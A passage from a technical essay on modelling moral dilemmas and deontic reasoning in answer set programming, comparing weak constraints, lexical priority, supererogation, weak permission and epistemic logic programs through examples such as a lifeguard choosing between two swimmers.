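:- join, stay.
:- join, farm.
```

| Answer set | Choice satisfied in the home rule | Choice satisfied in the war rule |
|---|---|---|
| {stay, dont_join} | first | second |
| {farm, dont_join} | second | second |
| {neither, join} | third | first |
| {neither, dont_join} | third | second |

*A Logical Charaterisation of Ordered Disjunction* (2010) lists three ways to order such answer sets. The Pareto ordering prefers one answer set to another if it does better on some rule and worse on none. Staying and joining are then the preferred options, as in asprin. The inclusion ordering, which first compares which rules get their first choice, gives the same result.

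The cardinality ordering compares how many rules get their first choice, then how many get their second, and so on. Staying and joining each give one rule its first choice, but staying gives the other rule its second choice and joining gives the other rule only its third, so staying ranks higher. If the programmer deleted `farm` from the list, staying and joining would tie. The promise again settles the dilemma, this time by pushing `neither` down to third place.

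*A Logical Characterization of the Preferred Models of Logic Programs* (2021) gives a newer definition, which compares the sets of better choices lost under each answer set. This definition keeps both staying and joining, because neither option's set of lost choices contains the other's.

### One life and a thousand headaches

Levels also stop the numbers from counting across ranks. Suppose the lifeguard can save a swimmer only by sounding a horn that gives everyone nearby a brief headache:

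```
1 {horn; silence} 1.
headache(1..1000) :- horn.
:~ silence. [1@3,life]
:~ headache(X). [1@2,X]
```

Sounding the horn carries a penalty of 1,000 at level 2 and silence carries a penalty of 1 at level 3, so sounding the horn is optimal. It would still be optimal if it caused a billion headaches. The partial order in asprin has the same effect, because fulfilling one higher-ranked duty makes up for violating any number of lower-ranked ones.

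Many people find this exactly right, and Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* cites a description of the principle as "obviously true". Strict duties, such as the ban on lying usually attributed to Kant, have the same structure. The lawyer Thomas Starkie held that one may never deliberately convict an innocent person, however many guilty people one would also convict. The philosopher John Rawls, who coined the term "lexical priority", ranked principles of justice this way. Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* reproduces his wording that basic liberties "can be restricted only for the sake of liberty", so a society may not trade them for any gain in wealth.

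One objection is that few pairs of duties have a fixed order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral dilemmas credits it to the philosopher W. D. Ross. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but the harm may be mild and the promise very important. If a program put preventing harm on the higher level, you would have to miss your best friend's wedding to bandage a scraped knee. To avoid this, the programmer would have to define an emergency narrowly enough to exclude minor injuries.

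The more technical objection concerns risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what to do when an act only might violate the higher duty, and finds three possible answers, none of them attractive. Applied to the horn, they are:

| When does the swimmer's life take priority? | Problem |
|---|---|
| whenever there is any chance of drowning | the lifeguard sounds the horn all day |
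| only when drowning is certain | it is never certain, so the priority never applies |
| when the chance is above a threshold | two permissible acts can be impermissible together |

To see the problem with a threshold, suppose it is 1% and the lifeguard watches two pools, each with its own horn. In each pool, one swimmer has a 0.9% chance of drowning. Each risk is below the threshold, so she may stay silent at either pool. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one swimmer drowns is about 1.8%, so she may not stay silent at both. Huemer's own example is criminal justice, where a court may be sure enough of guilt in every trial, yet the system will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

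Reducing the weight in proportion to the risk doesn't avoid the first problem. If certain death has a weight of 1,000,000 at level 3, a one-in-a-million chance of death has a weight of 1, which still takes priority over any number of headaches at level 2.

Levels avoid one difficulty with treating death as an infinite loss. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Any chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so the three drugs would rank equally. With finite weights at a separate level, the safest drug ranks first. Smith responds to the problem of risk by ignoring some risks altogether, choosing them by how abnormal the outcome would be, not just by how improbable it is.

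Putting both considerations on one level also removes the problem of risk. If the programmer replaces `[1@3,life]` with `[5000@2,life]`, the horn is optimal for up to 4,999 headaches. A 1% chance of drowning then has a weight of 50, and risks add up without a sudden threshold. But someone has to choose the figure of 5,000. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On that view, no figure is correct.

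### What happens to the losing duty

In Plato's dilemma, the cost of 1 at level 2 poorly represents your broken promise to meet your friend. The headaches also have a cost at level 2, even though causing headaches in order to save a life need not break a promise or wrong anyone.

Philosophers have long debated whether anything of the losing duty should remain after a moral conflict. Bernard Williams in 1965 and Ruth Marcus in 1980 argued from what people feel after such a conflict, which philosophers call moral residue or remainder. On this argument, Sartre's student will rightly feel remorse for leaving his mother if he joins the fight, or for not fighting if he stays. Remorse is appropriate only if one has done something wrong, so he does wrong whatever he chooses, which makes his situation a dilemma.

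According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the critics' two main replies is that the argument assumes what it should prove. Everyone agrees that the student should feel bad, but he might feel regret, which doesn't involve believing that one has done wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anesthetic will intensely regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel remorse instead assumes that he did wrong.

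The other reply is that even guilt or a duty to make amends can be appropriate without wrongdoing. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person they promised. In another example, a careful driver kills a boy whose sled slides under the car. The driver is not at fault, but we would be disturbed if he announced that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology.

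These replies show that the feelings alone don't establish a dilemma. Ostinelli (2009), in *I dilemmi morali e il significato del rincrescimento*, reaches the same conclusion about the regret people feel over their own acts. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why one should regret not acting on a defeated reason. But the replies don't rule out that something remains of the losing duty. Ross rejected dilemmas and still thought the friend was owed something, so a program that drops the promise and keeps no record of it is inadequate on his view too.

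Hatschka and colleagues' template for contrary-to-duty norms can add the amends. In the program for Plato's dilemma, this takes two more lines:

```
act(apologize).
:~ -do(meet), -ob(apologize). [1@2,apologize]
```

The optimal answer set now contains `ob(apologize)` and still contains `-ob(meet)`, so you ought to apologize for missing a dinner that you had no duty to attend. This odd-sounding result is close to what Ross believed about justified breaches of promises.

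Someone who believes in dilemmas will want the duty itself on record. For that, the programmer can combine weak constraints with the `duty` facts and the `violated` rule from the repaired lifeguard program:

```
duty(help). duty(meet).
1 {do(help); do(meet)} 1.
:~ duty(help), not do(help). [1@3,help]
:~ duty(meet), not do(meet). [1@2,meet]
violated(X) :- duty(X), not do(X).
apologize :- violated(meet).
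```

The weak constraints still choose the hospital, and the optimal answer set contains `duty(meet)`, `violated(meet)` and `apologize`.

The label `violated` doesn't determine whether you should feel remorse or only regret. A programmer who rejects dilemmas could replace it with `unfulfilled` without otherwise changing the rules.

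## Separating the obligatory from the merely permitted

The label `violated(meet)` appears only because the programmer listed the duties as facts. It would be more useful if one could tell from the answer sets themselves which acts are obligatory. The natural proposal is to compare the optimal ones:

- An act is obligatory if it is in every optimal answer set.
- It is merely permitted if it is in some of them but not all.
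- It is forbidden if it is in none.

The obligatory acts are then the cautious consequences of the optimal answer sets. Horty's disjunctive account applies the same idea to extensions. In Plato's dilemma the test gives the right result, because taking your child to the hospital is in the only optimal answer set. It is also right about the caps:

```
1 {wear(red); wear(blue); wear(no_cap)} 1.
:~ wear(no_cap). [1@2]
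```

The optimal answer sets are {wear(red)} and {wear(blue)}, so each cap is merely permitted and a bare head is forbidden.

### Where the test goes wrong

The lifeguard's program produces the same pattern as the caps:

```
{save(ann); save(ben)}.
:- save(ann), save(ben).
:~ not save(ann). [1@2,ann]
:~ not save(ben). [1@2,ben]
```

Each rescue is in one of the two optimal answer sets, so under the test both are merely permitted, like wearing either cap. A remaining penalty is not a reliable sign of a dilemma, even though each rescue has a penalty of 1 and each cap has none. The optimal answer set in Plato's dilemma also has a penalty, and the caps would too if neither was free and the programmer penalized spending money.

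Facts that nobody can change cause a different problem. Deontic logicians know it from the Good Samaritan paradox, in which Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. Helping a robbed man entails that he has been robbed, so by the principle of inheritance Smith ought to have been robbed. The all-or-some test has the same result:

```
robbed.
{help}.
:~ robbed, not help. [1@2]
```

The only optimal answer set is {robbed, help}, so the test counts the robbery as obligatory, along with the help. Gupta and colleagues suggest reading the duty as conditional, `:- robbed, not help`, which never requires a robbery. That is a sensible way to write the duty, but the test still counts the robbery as obligatory because the fact `robbed` is in every answer set.

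One can exclude the robbery by also requiring that an obligatory act be missing from at least one answer set, optimal or not. This still counts avoidable side effects as obligatory. If the lifeguard has to sound a horn to save a swimmer, the optimal answer set includes the 1,000 headaches the horn causes. She could have avoided them by staying silent, so she would have a duty to cause them. The programmer therefore also has to mark which statements describe acts.

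The test leaves no room for going beyond duty either. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but not morally required. *Accounting for Context* (2026) gives the example of jumping into a stormy sea to save someone from drowning, which is more than one can reasonably expect of anybody. Suppose a passer-by has a duty to call the coastguard and could also jump in:

```
{call; jump_in}.
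:~ not call. [1@2,call]
:~ not jump_in. [1@1,jump_in]
```

| Answer set | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {} | 1 | 1 |
| {call} | 0 | 1 |
| {jump_in} | 1 | 0 |
| {call, jump_in} | 0 | 0 |

Only the last answer set is optimal, so jumping in is as obligatory as making the call. Act utilitarianism has the same consequence, since it permits only the act with the highest total utility. Deleting the last line of the program would make jumping in merely permitted, but then nothing in the program would represent it as better than staying on the beach.

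Finally, a duty disappears when a stronger one overrides it. In Plato's dilemma, meeting your friend for dinner is in no optimal answer set and is therefore forbidden. That may be a fair verdict when your child needs a doctor, but going to the cinema would be forbidden in exactly the same way, even though you had promised only the dinner.

### Hard constraints for duties, weak constraints for ideals

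Jumping into the sea became obligatory because the program used weak constraints both for a duty and for an ideal. A programmer can separate the two by making the duty a hard constraint:

```
{call; jump_in}.
:- not call.
:~ not jump_in. [1@1,jump_in]
```

An act is obligatory if it is in every answer set, optimal or not, and the optimal answer sets show what it would be best to do. Finding both takes two runs of the solver, one with the weak constraints and one without. The program has the answer sets {call} and {call, jump_in}, and the second is optimal. Calling the coastguard is therefore obligatory, while jumping in is best but only permitted, as a supererogatory act should be.

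The description also fits some other acts. Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley programs have much the same structure, with a ban that determines what Hank may do and a filter that picks the better outcome. Throwing the switch is permitted and best, but it would be strange to praise Hank as generous for it, since it kills a man. If a programmer used a weak constraint to prefer the cheaper of two caps, buying the cheaper cap would also count as going beyond duty. This reading makes sense only if the weak constraints represent moral ideals.

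A greater problem is that many duties can be overridden. Take Plato's dilemma again, with the duty to help your child as a hard constraint:

```
{meet; help}.
:- meet, help.
:- emergency, not help.
```

There are three ways to add the promise, and each has a drawback:

| Line for the promise | Without an emergency | With an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| `:- not meet.` | meeting is obligatory | no answer set |
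| `:- not meet, not emergency.` | meeting is obligatory | the promise lapses |
| `:~ not meet. [1@1,meet]` | meeting is permitted and best | helping is obligatory, at a cost of 1 |

With the weak constraint, keeping an ordinary promise when there is no emergency becomes an act of generosity, like jumping into the sea. The rule with an exception works best, and Gupta and colleagues treat overridden duties in a similar way, comparing dropping the duty to what a human would do. But the programmer has to foresee every kind of emergency, and exceptions don't help the lifeguard, because they either let her stand by or merge her two duties into one.

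Exceptions also make obligations easy to lose. Suppose the programmer excuses the passer-by from calling if the phone is broken, and leaves it open whether it is:

```
{phone_broken}.
:- not call, not phone_broken.
```

In some answer sets the phone is broken and there is no call, so calling is merely permitted, no matter how rarely phones break. Doerpmund describes the same weakness in skeptical reasoning about birds. Most kinds of bird can fly, but someone who doesn't know what kind of bird Tweety is can't conclude that Tweety flies, because in one extension Tweety is an emu.

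It is better to keep the duties as weak constraints and put the ideals on a level below all of them. The programmer runs the solver once without the ideals, to find out what is obligatory, and a second time with them, to find out what is best. For the passer-by, the optimal answer sets of the first run are {call} and {call, jump_in}, as they should be. The three methods compare as follows:

| Act | Original test | Duties as hard constraints | Ideals on a lower level |
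|---|---|---|---|
| jumping into the sea | obligatory | permitted and best | permitted and best |
| keeping a promise, no emergency | obligatory | obligatory | obligatory |
| keeping a promise in an emergency | forbidden | no answer set without an exception | forbidden |
| saving Ann, saving Ben | each merely permitted | no answer set | each merely permitted |

Putting ideals on a lower level accommodates generosity without making every duty absolute, but it still doesn't distinguish the lifeguard's choice between two rescues from a choice between two caps.

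### Optional acts in the common core

A program can derive obligations as statements, so that they don't have to be inferred from the pattern of answer sets. Hatschka and colleagues' common core does this with the labels `ob` for obligatory and `fb` for forbidden. An act that is neither is optional.

The core handles unavoidable facts well. It labels only what the programmer has listed as acts, so `robbed` gets no label. Even a listed act that the agent can't avoid doesn't become obligatory, because the agent performs it anyway and the label would only add a penalty. Standard deontic logic has a rule that every theorem is obligatory, and Hatschka and colleagues point out that their program would not derive such obligations.

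Acts beyond duty work too, if the programmer attaches the duty to `ob` and the ideal to `do`:

```
act(call). act(jump_in).
:~ -ob(call). [1@2,call]
:~ -do(jump_in). [1@1,jump_in]
```

In the only optimal answer set, the passer-by does both, calling is obligatory and jumping in is optional.

The lifeguard is the harder test. With equal weights, her program is:

```
act(save_ann). act(save_ben).
:- do(save_ann), do(save_ben).
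:~ -ob(save_ann). [1@2,save_ann]
:~ -ob(save_ben). [1@2,save_ben]
```

The common core and the physical limit together leave 12 answer sets:

| Saving Ann | Saving Ben | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| obligatory | optional | 1 | 1 |
| optional | obligatory | 1 | 1 |
| obligatory | forbidden | 1 | 2 |
| forbidden | obligatory | 1 | 2 |
| not obligatory (8 answer sets) | not obligatory | 2 | 0 to 2 |

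The first two are optimal. In one, the lifeguard has a duty to save Ann, and saving Ben is optional. In the other, the reverse holds. Neither side in the debate about dilemmas would accept either description. Someone who believes in dilemmas thinks both rescues are obligatory, and someone like Brink thinks neither is. The two rescues get different labels even though the swimmers have equal claims, and the rescue she fails to carry out looks like a favor she chose not to do.

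The caps can end up with the same labels. Written as one of Hatschka and colleagues' either-or norms, the duty to wear a cap is:

```
act(red). act(blue).
:- do(red), do(blue).
:~ -ob(red), -ob(blue). [1@2,cap]
```

In one optimal answer set the red cap is obligatory and the blue one is optional, and in the other it is the reverse. The only difference from the lifeguard's case is the cost at level 2, which is now 0. To get better labels, the programmer can list wearing a cap as a separate act and add rules so that anyone who wears the red or the blue cap counts as wearing a cap, and nobody else does. Wearing a cap is then obligatory and both colors are optional. The same technique would give the lifeguard a duty to save somebody and make each rescue optional, which is Brink's view. The core can therefore represent a free choice within a duty, but it can't label both rescues as obligatory,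 because it deletes every answer set in which an agent fails to do something obligatory.

For the same reason, the labels can't show whether an agent violates a prohibition or a stronger norm overrides it. Piazza and Sabatini distinguish these cases in their version of the fence example, where dog owners' duty to put up a fence overrides the ban, while anyone else who puts one up violates it. The common core gives both cases the label `-fb(fence)`.

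### Weak permission when duties conflict

The common core is a guess at which acts are obligatory, but many programs derive permissions by default, with rules such as `permitted(X) :- act(X), not forbidden(X)`. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, argues that this method fails when duties conflict.

Governatori defines an act as weakly permitted if no obligation to do the opposite can be derived. This can happen because no norm requires the opposite or because the norm that requires it doesn't apply. *Deontic Argumentation* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2025) illustrates the second case with an Italian law that punishes public officers for knowingly signing forged documents. The law doesn't cover an officer who signs a document without realizing it is forged, so the signing is weakly permitted. Answer set programs can handle both cases.

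The difficulty arises when a norm does apply but conflicts with another. Suppose one rule requires the lifeguard to save Ben, and another bans her from the water during a storm and so requires her to leave him:

```
ob(save) :- not ob(leave).
ob(leave) :- not ob(save).
weak(save) :- not ob(leave).
weak(leave) :- not ob(save).
```

Governatori's programs also contain a rule that whatever is obligatory is explicitly permitted, and hard constraints that rule out an obligation to do something together with an obligation or explicit permission to do the opposite. Leaving these out doesn't affect the result. There are two answer sets:

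| Answer set | Obligation | Weak permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | save Ben | save Ben |
| 2 | leave Ben | leave Ben |

Under cautious reasoning, the program yields neither obligation. By the definition, both acts should then be weakly permitted, since no obligation to do the opposite of either was derived. But each weak permission is in only one answer set, so cautious reasoning doesn't yield the permissions either.

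A hard constraint prevents any answer set from containing both obligations, and each obligation follows if the other is absent, so every answer set contains exactly one. That obligation blocks the weak permission to do the opposite. Since each obligation appears in some answer set, neither weak permission is in all of them.

This last step assumes that nothing else in the program settles the conflict. The published theorem omits that assumption and covers any program that contains the two clashing rules. Adding the fact `ob(save)` leaves both rules in place, but the program then has only one answer set, which contains `weak(save)`.

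Governatori proves the same for two other ways of drawing conclusions. The well-founded semantics gives a program a single model in which statements can be true, false or undefined. Each of the lifeguard's obligations depends on the absence of the other, so both remain undefined, and so do the weak permissions. The grounded semantics, from argumentation theory, accepts an argument only if nothing attacks it or if already accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. The arguments for the two obligations attack each other, and each attacks the weak permission to do the opposite, so the grounded semantics accepts none of them.

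This matters when another norm depends on the permission. Governatori's example is the Sea Watch 3, a ship on a mission to rescue migrants in the Mediterranean in 2019. Maritime law required it to assist vessels in distress, while an Italian government decree banned it from rescuing migrants in waters near Italy. Under a third norm, ships permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear of the area. If the conflict between the first two norms makes it weakly permitted not to assist, a crew that stays in the area breaks the third norm; otherwise, the crew may stay. An Italian court decided that maritime law prevailed in this case, which in a program would amount to adding the fact `ob(assist)`.

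Governatori concludes that approaches based on these semantics can't offer "a proper model of full deontic reasoning". That goes too far, because a conflict shouldn't always create permissions. Governatori and Rotolo themselves argue in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning* that the law sometimes requires lawyers to let an unresolved conflict spread to other norms and sometimes requires them to confine it. Cautious reasoning suits cases where the conflict should spread. Until someone decides whether the ship must assist, it also remains undecided whether the ship must keep clear.

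Several approaches avoid the result. Brave reasoning yields both weak permissions, but it also yields both obligations, so the lifeguard would be obliged to save Ben and also permitted to leave him. A programmer can instead write both obligations as facts and drop the constraint against conflicts. The program then has one answer set with two obligations and no weak permission, which suits someone who believes that neither act is permitted in a dilemma.

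*Deontic Argumentation* offers a new semantics that accepts both weak permissions in two steps:

1. Reject each argument for an obligation if an argument with accepted premises attacks it. The two obligations eliminate each other.
2. Accept a weak permission once every argument for the opposite obligation has been rejected.

Governatori and Rotolo prove that this always gives a single, conflict-free result. They expect it to match defeasible deontic logic, the logic behind the original Pac-Man supervisor. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) explains that one can prove in that logic that an obligation is not derivable, and that such a proof establishes a weak permission.

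The new semantics is less helpful for the choice between Ann and Ben. Suppose each swimmer's danger creates an obligation to save that swimmer and an obligation not to save the other. All four obligations eliminate one another, so the lifeguard may save or leave Ann and may save or leave Ben. This result does not require her to save anybody, so the programmer would have to add a separate duty to save at least one.

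### Rules that refer to all answer sets

In the answer set version of Governatori's result, `not ob(save)` is evaluated in one answer set at a time, while weak permission depends on what one can derive from the whole program. Epistemic logic programs, which Michael Gelfond proposed in 1991, can express this difference. They add the operators `K` and `M`, where `K p` holds if p is in every answer set and `M p` holds if p is in at least one.

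Fandinno, Faber and Gelfond (2021), in *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications*, explain the operators with a college that awards scholarships. Students with high grades are eligible, and so are minority students with fair grades. A committee should interview everyone whose eligibility the rules don't determine. All that the college knows about Mike is that his grades are fair or high, so the program has one answer set in which he is eligible and one in which he isn't known to be. The rule for interviews is:

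```
interview(X) :- not K eligible(X), not K -eligible(X).
```

The program derives `interview(mike)` in both answer sets. In ordinary answer set programming, one can check from outside the program whether Mike is eligible in every answer set, but a rule in the program can't use the result.

For weak permission, the programmer replaces two lines of the lifeguard's program:

```
ob(save) :- not ob(leave).
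ob(leave) :- not ob(save).
weak(save) :- not K ob(leave).
weak(leave) :- not K ob(save).
```

To check this by hand, one guesses a collection of answer sets, replaces each expression containing `K` or `M` with its truth value in that collection, and works out the answer sets of the resulting program. If these match the guess, the collection is called a world view. Here the natural guess has two answer sets, one with `ob(save)` and the other with `ob(leave)`, and each contains both weak permissions. Neither obligation is in both sets, so the last two rules become the facts `weak(save)` and `weak(leave)`, which confirms the guess. Cautious reasoning now yields both weak permissions, as Governatori's definition requires.

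One of these answer sets contains both an obligation to save Ben and a weak permission to leave him. The two are consistent if one reads the obligation as one side of an unresolved conflict and the permission as a statement about the whole program. But a programmer who mixes the two in later rules could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

World views can also separate an agent's options from the circumstances. Suppose it is dark and Ian can't tell whether a man or a rock is next to him on the footbridge:

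```
man :- not rock.
rock :- not man.
shove :- not K watch.
watch :- not K shove.
intentional_killing :- shove, man.
:- M intentional_killing.
```

Without the last line there are two world views, one for shoving and one for watching, and each contains one answer set for the man and one for the rock. The last line eliminates the world view for shoving, because Ian kills a man in one of its answer sets. Ian therefore has to watch, and nobody has to group the answer sets by circumstance afterwards. Fandinno and colleagues use the same idea for plans that must work in every possible initial situation. If an agent wants to shoot a turkey and doesn't know whether the gun is loaded, a safe plan is to pull the trigger, load the gun and pull the trigger again.

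With these operators, an obligation could support itself. Under Gelfond's 1994 definition, the rule `p :- K p` has two world views, one without p and one in which p is true only because the agent already believes it. Researchers have proposed many other definitions to prevent this, and *Refining Gelfond Rationality Principle* (2025) proposes further revisions to the principles for choosing between them. The programs for the scholarship and the weak permissions avoid the problem because they have layers, and rules in the upper layer use `K` only for statements that the lower layer has already determined. World views can also be hard to compute. Deciding whether a program has one under a later definition by Yi-Dong Shen and Thomas Eiter is at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, a scale of increasingly hard problems, according to *About epistemic negation and world views in Epistemic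 Logic Programs* (2019). Deciding whether a program has an answer set is at the first level, or at the second if the program contains disjunctions.

When duties have priorities, `K` and `M` also cover too much, because they range over all answer sets and the all-or-some test needs only the optimal ones. A related language adds quantifiers that let a program require something of every answer set of another program. Mazzotta, Ricca and Truszczynski (2024), in *Quantifying over Optimum Answer Sets*, extended it with weak constraints. Cuteri, Mazzotta and Ricca (2026), in *2-ASP(Q) programs with weak constraints*, present faster methods for programs with two quantifiers and report that they work well on hard benchmarks. A program in such a language could apply the all-or-some test itself and use the result, for instance to make the passer-by's jump a reason for a medal.

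None of these operators can distinguish the lifeguard's two rescues from the two caps if the programs differ only in the names they use. A programmer could add a rule that derives `dilemma` when two incompatible acts are each obligatory in some answer set and neither is obligatory in all. This works for the lifeguard if default rules produce her obligations. But it also derives `dilemma` for the choice of cap if the programmer wrote that choice as `ob(red) :- not ob(blue)` and `ob(blue) :- not ob(red)`.
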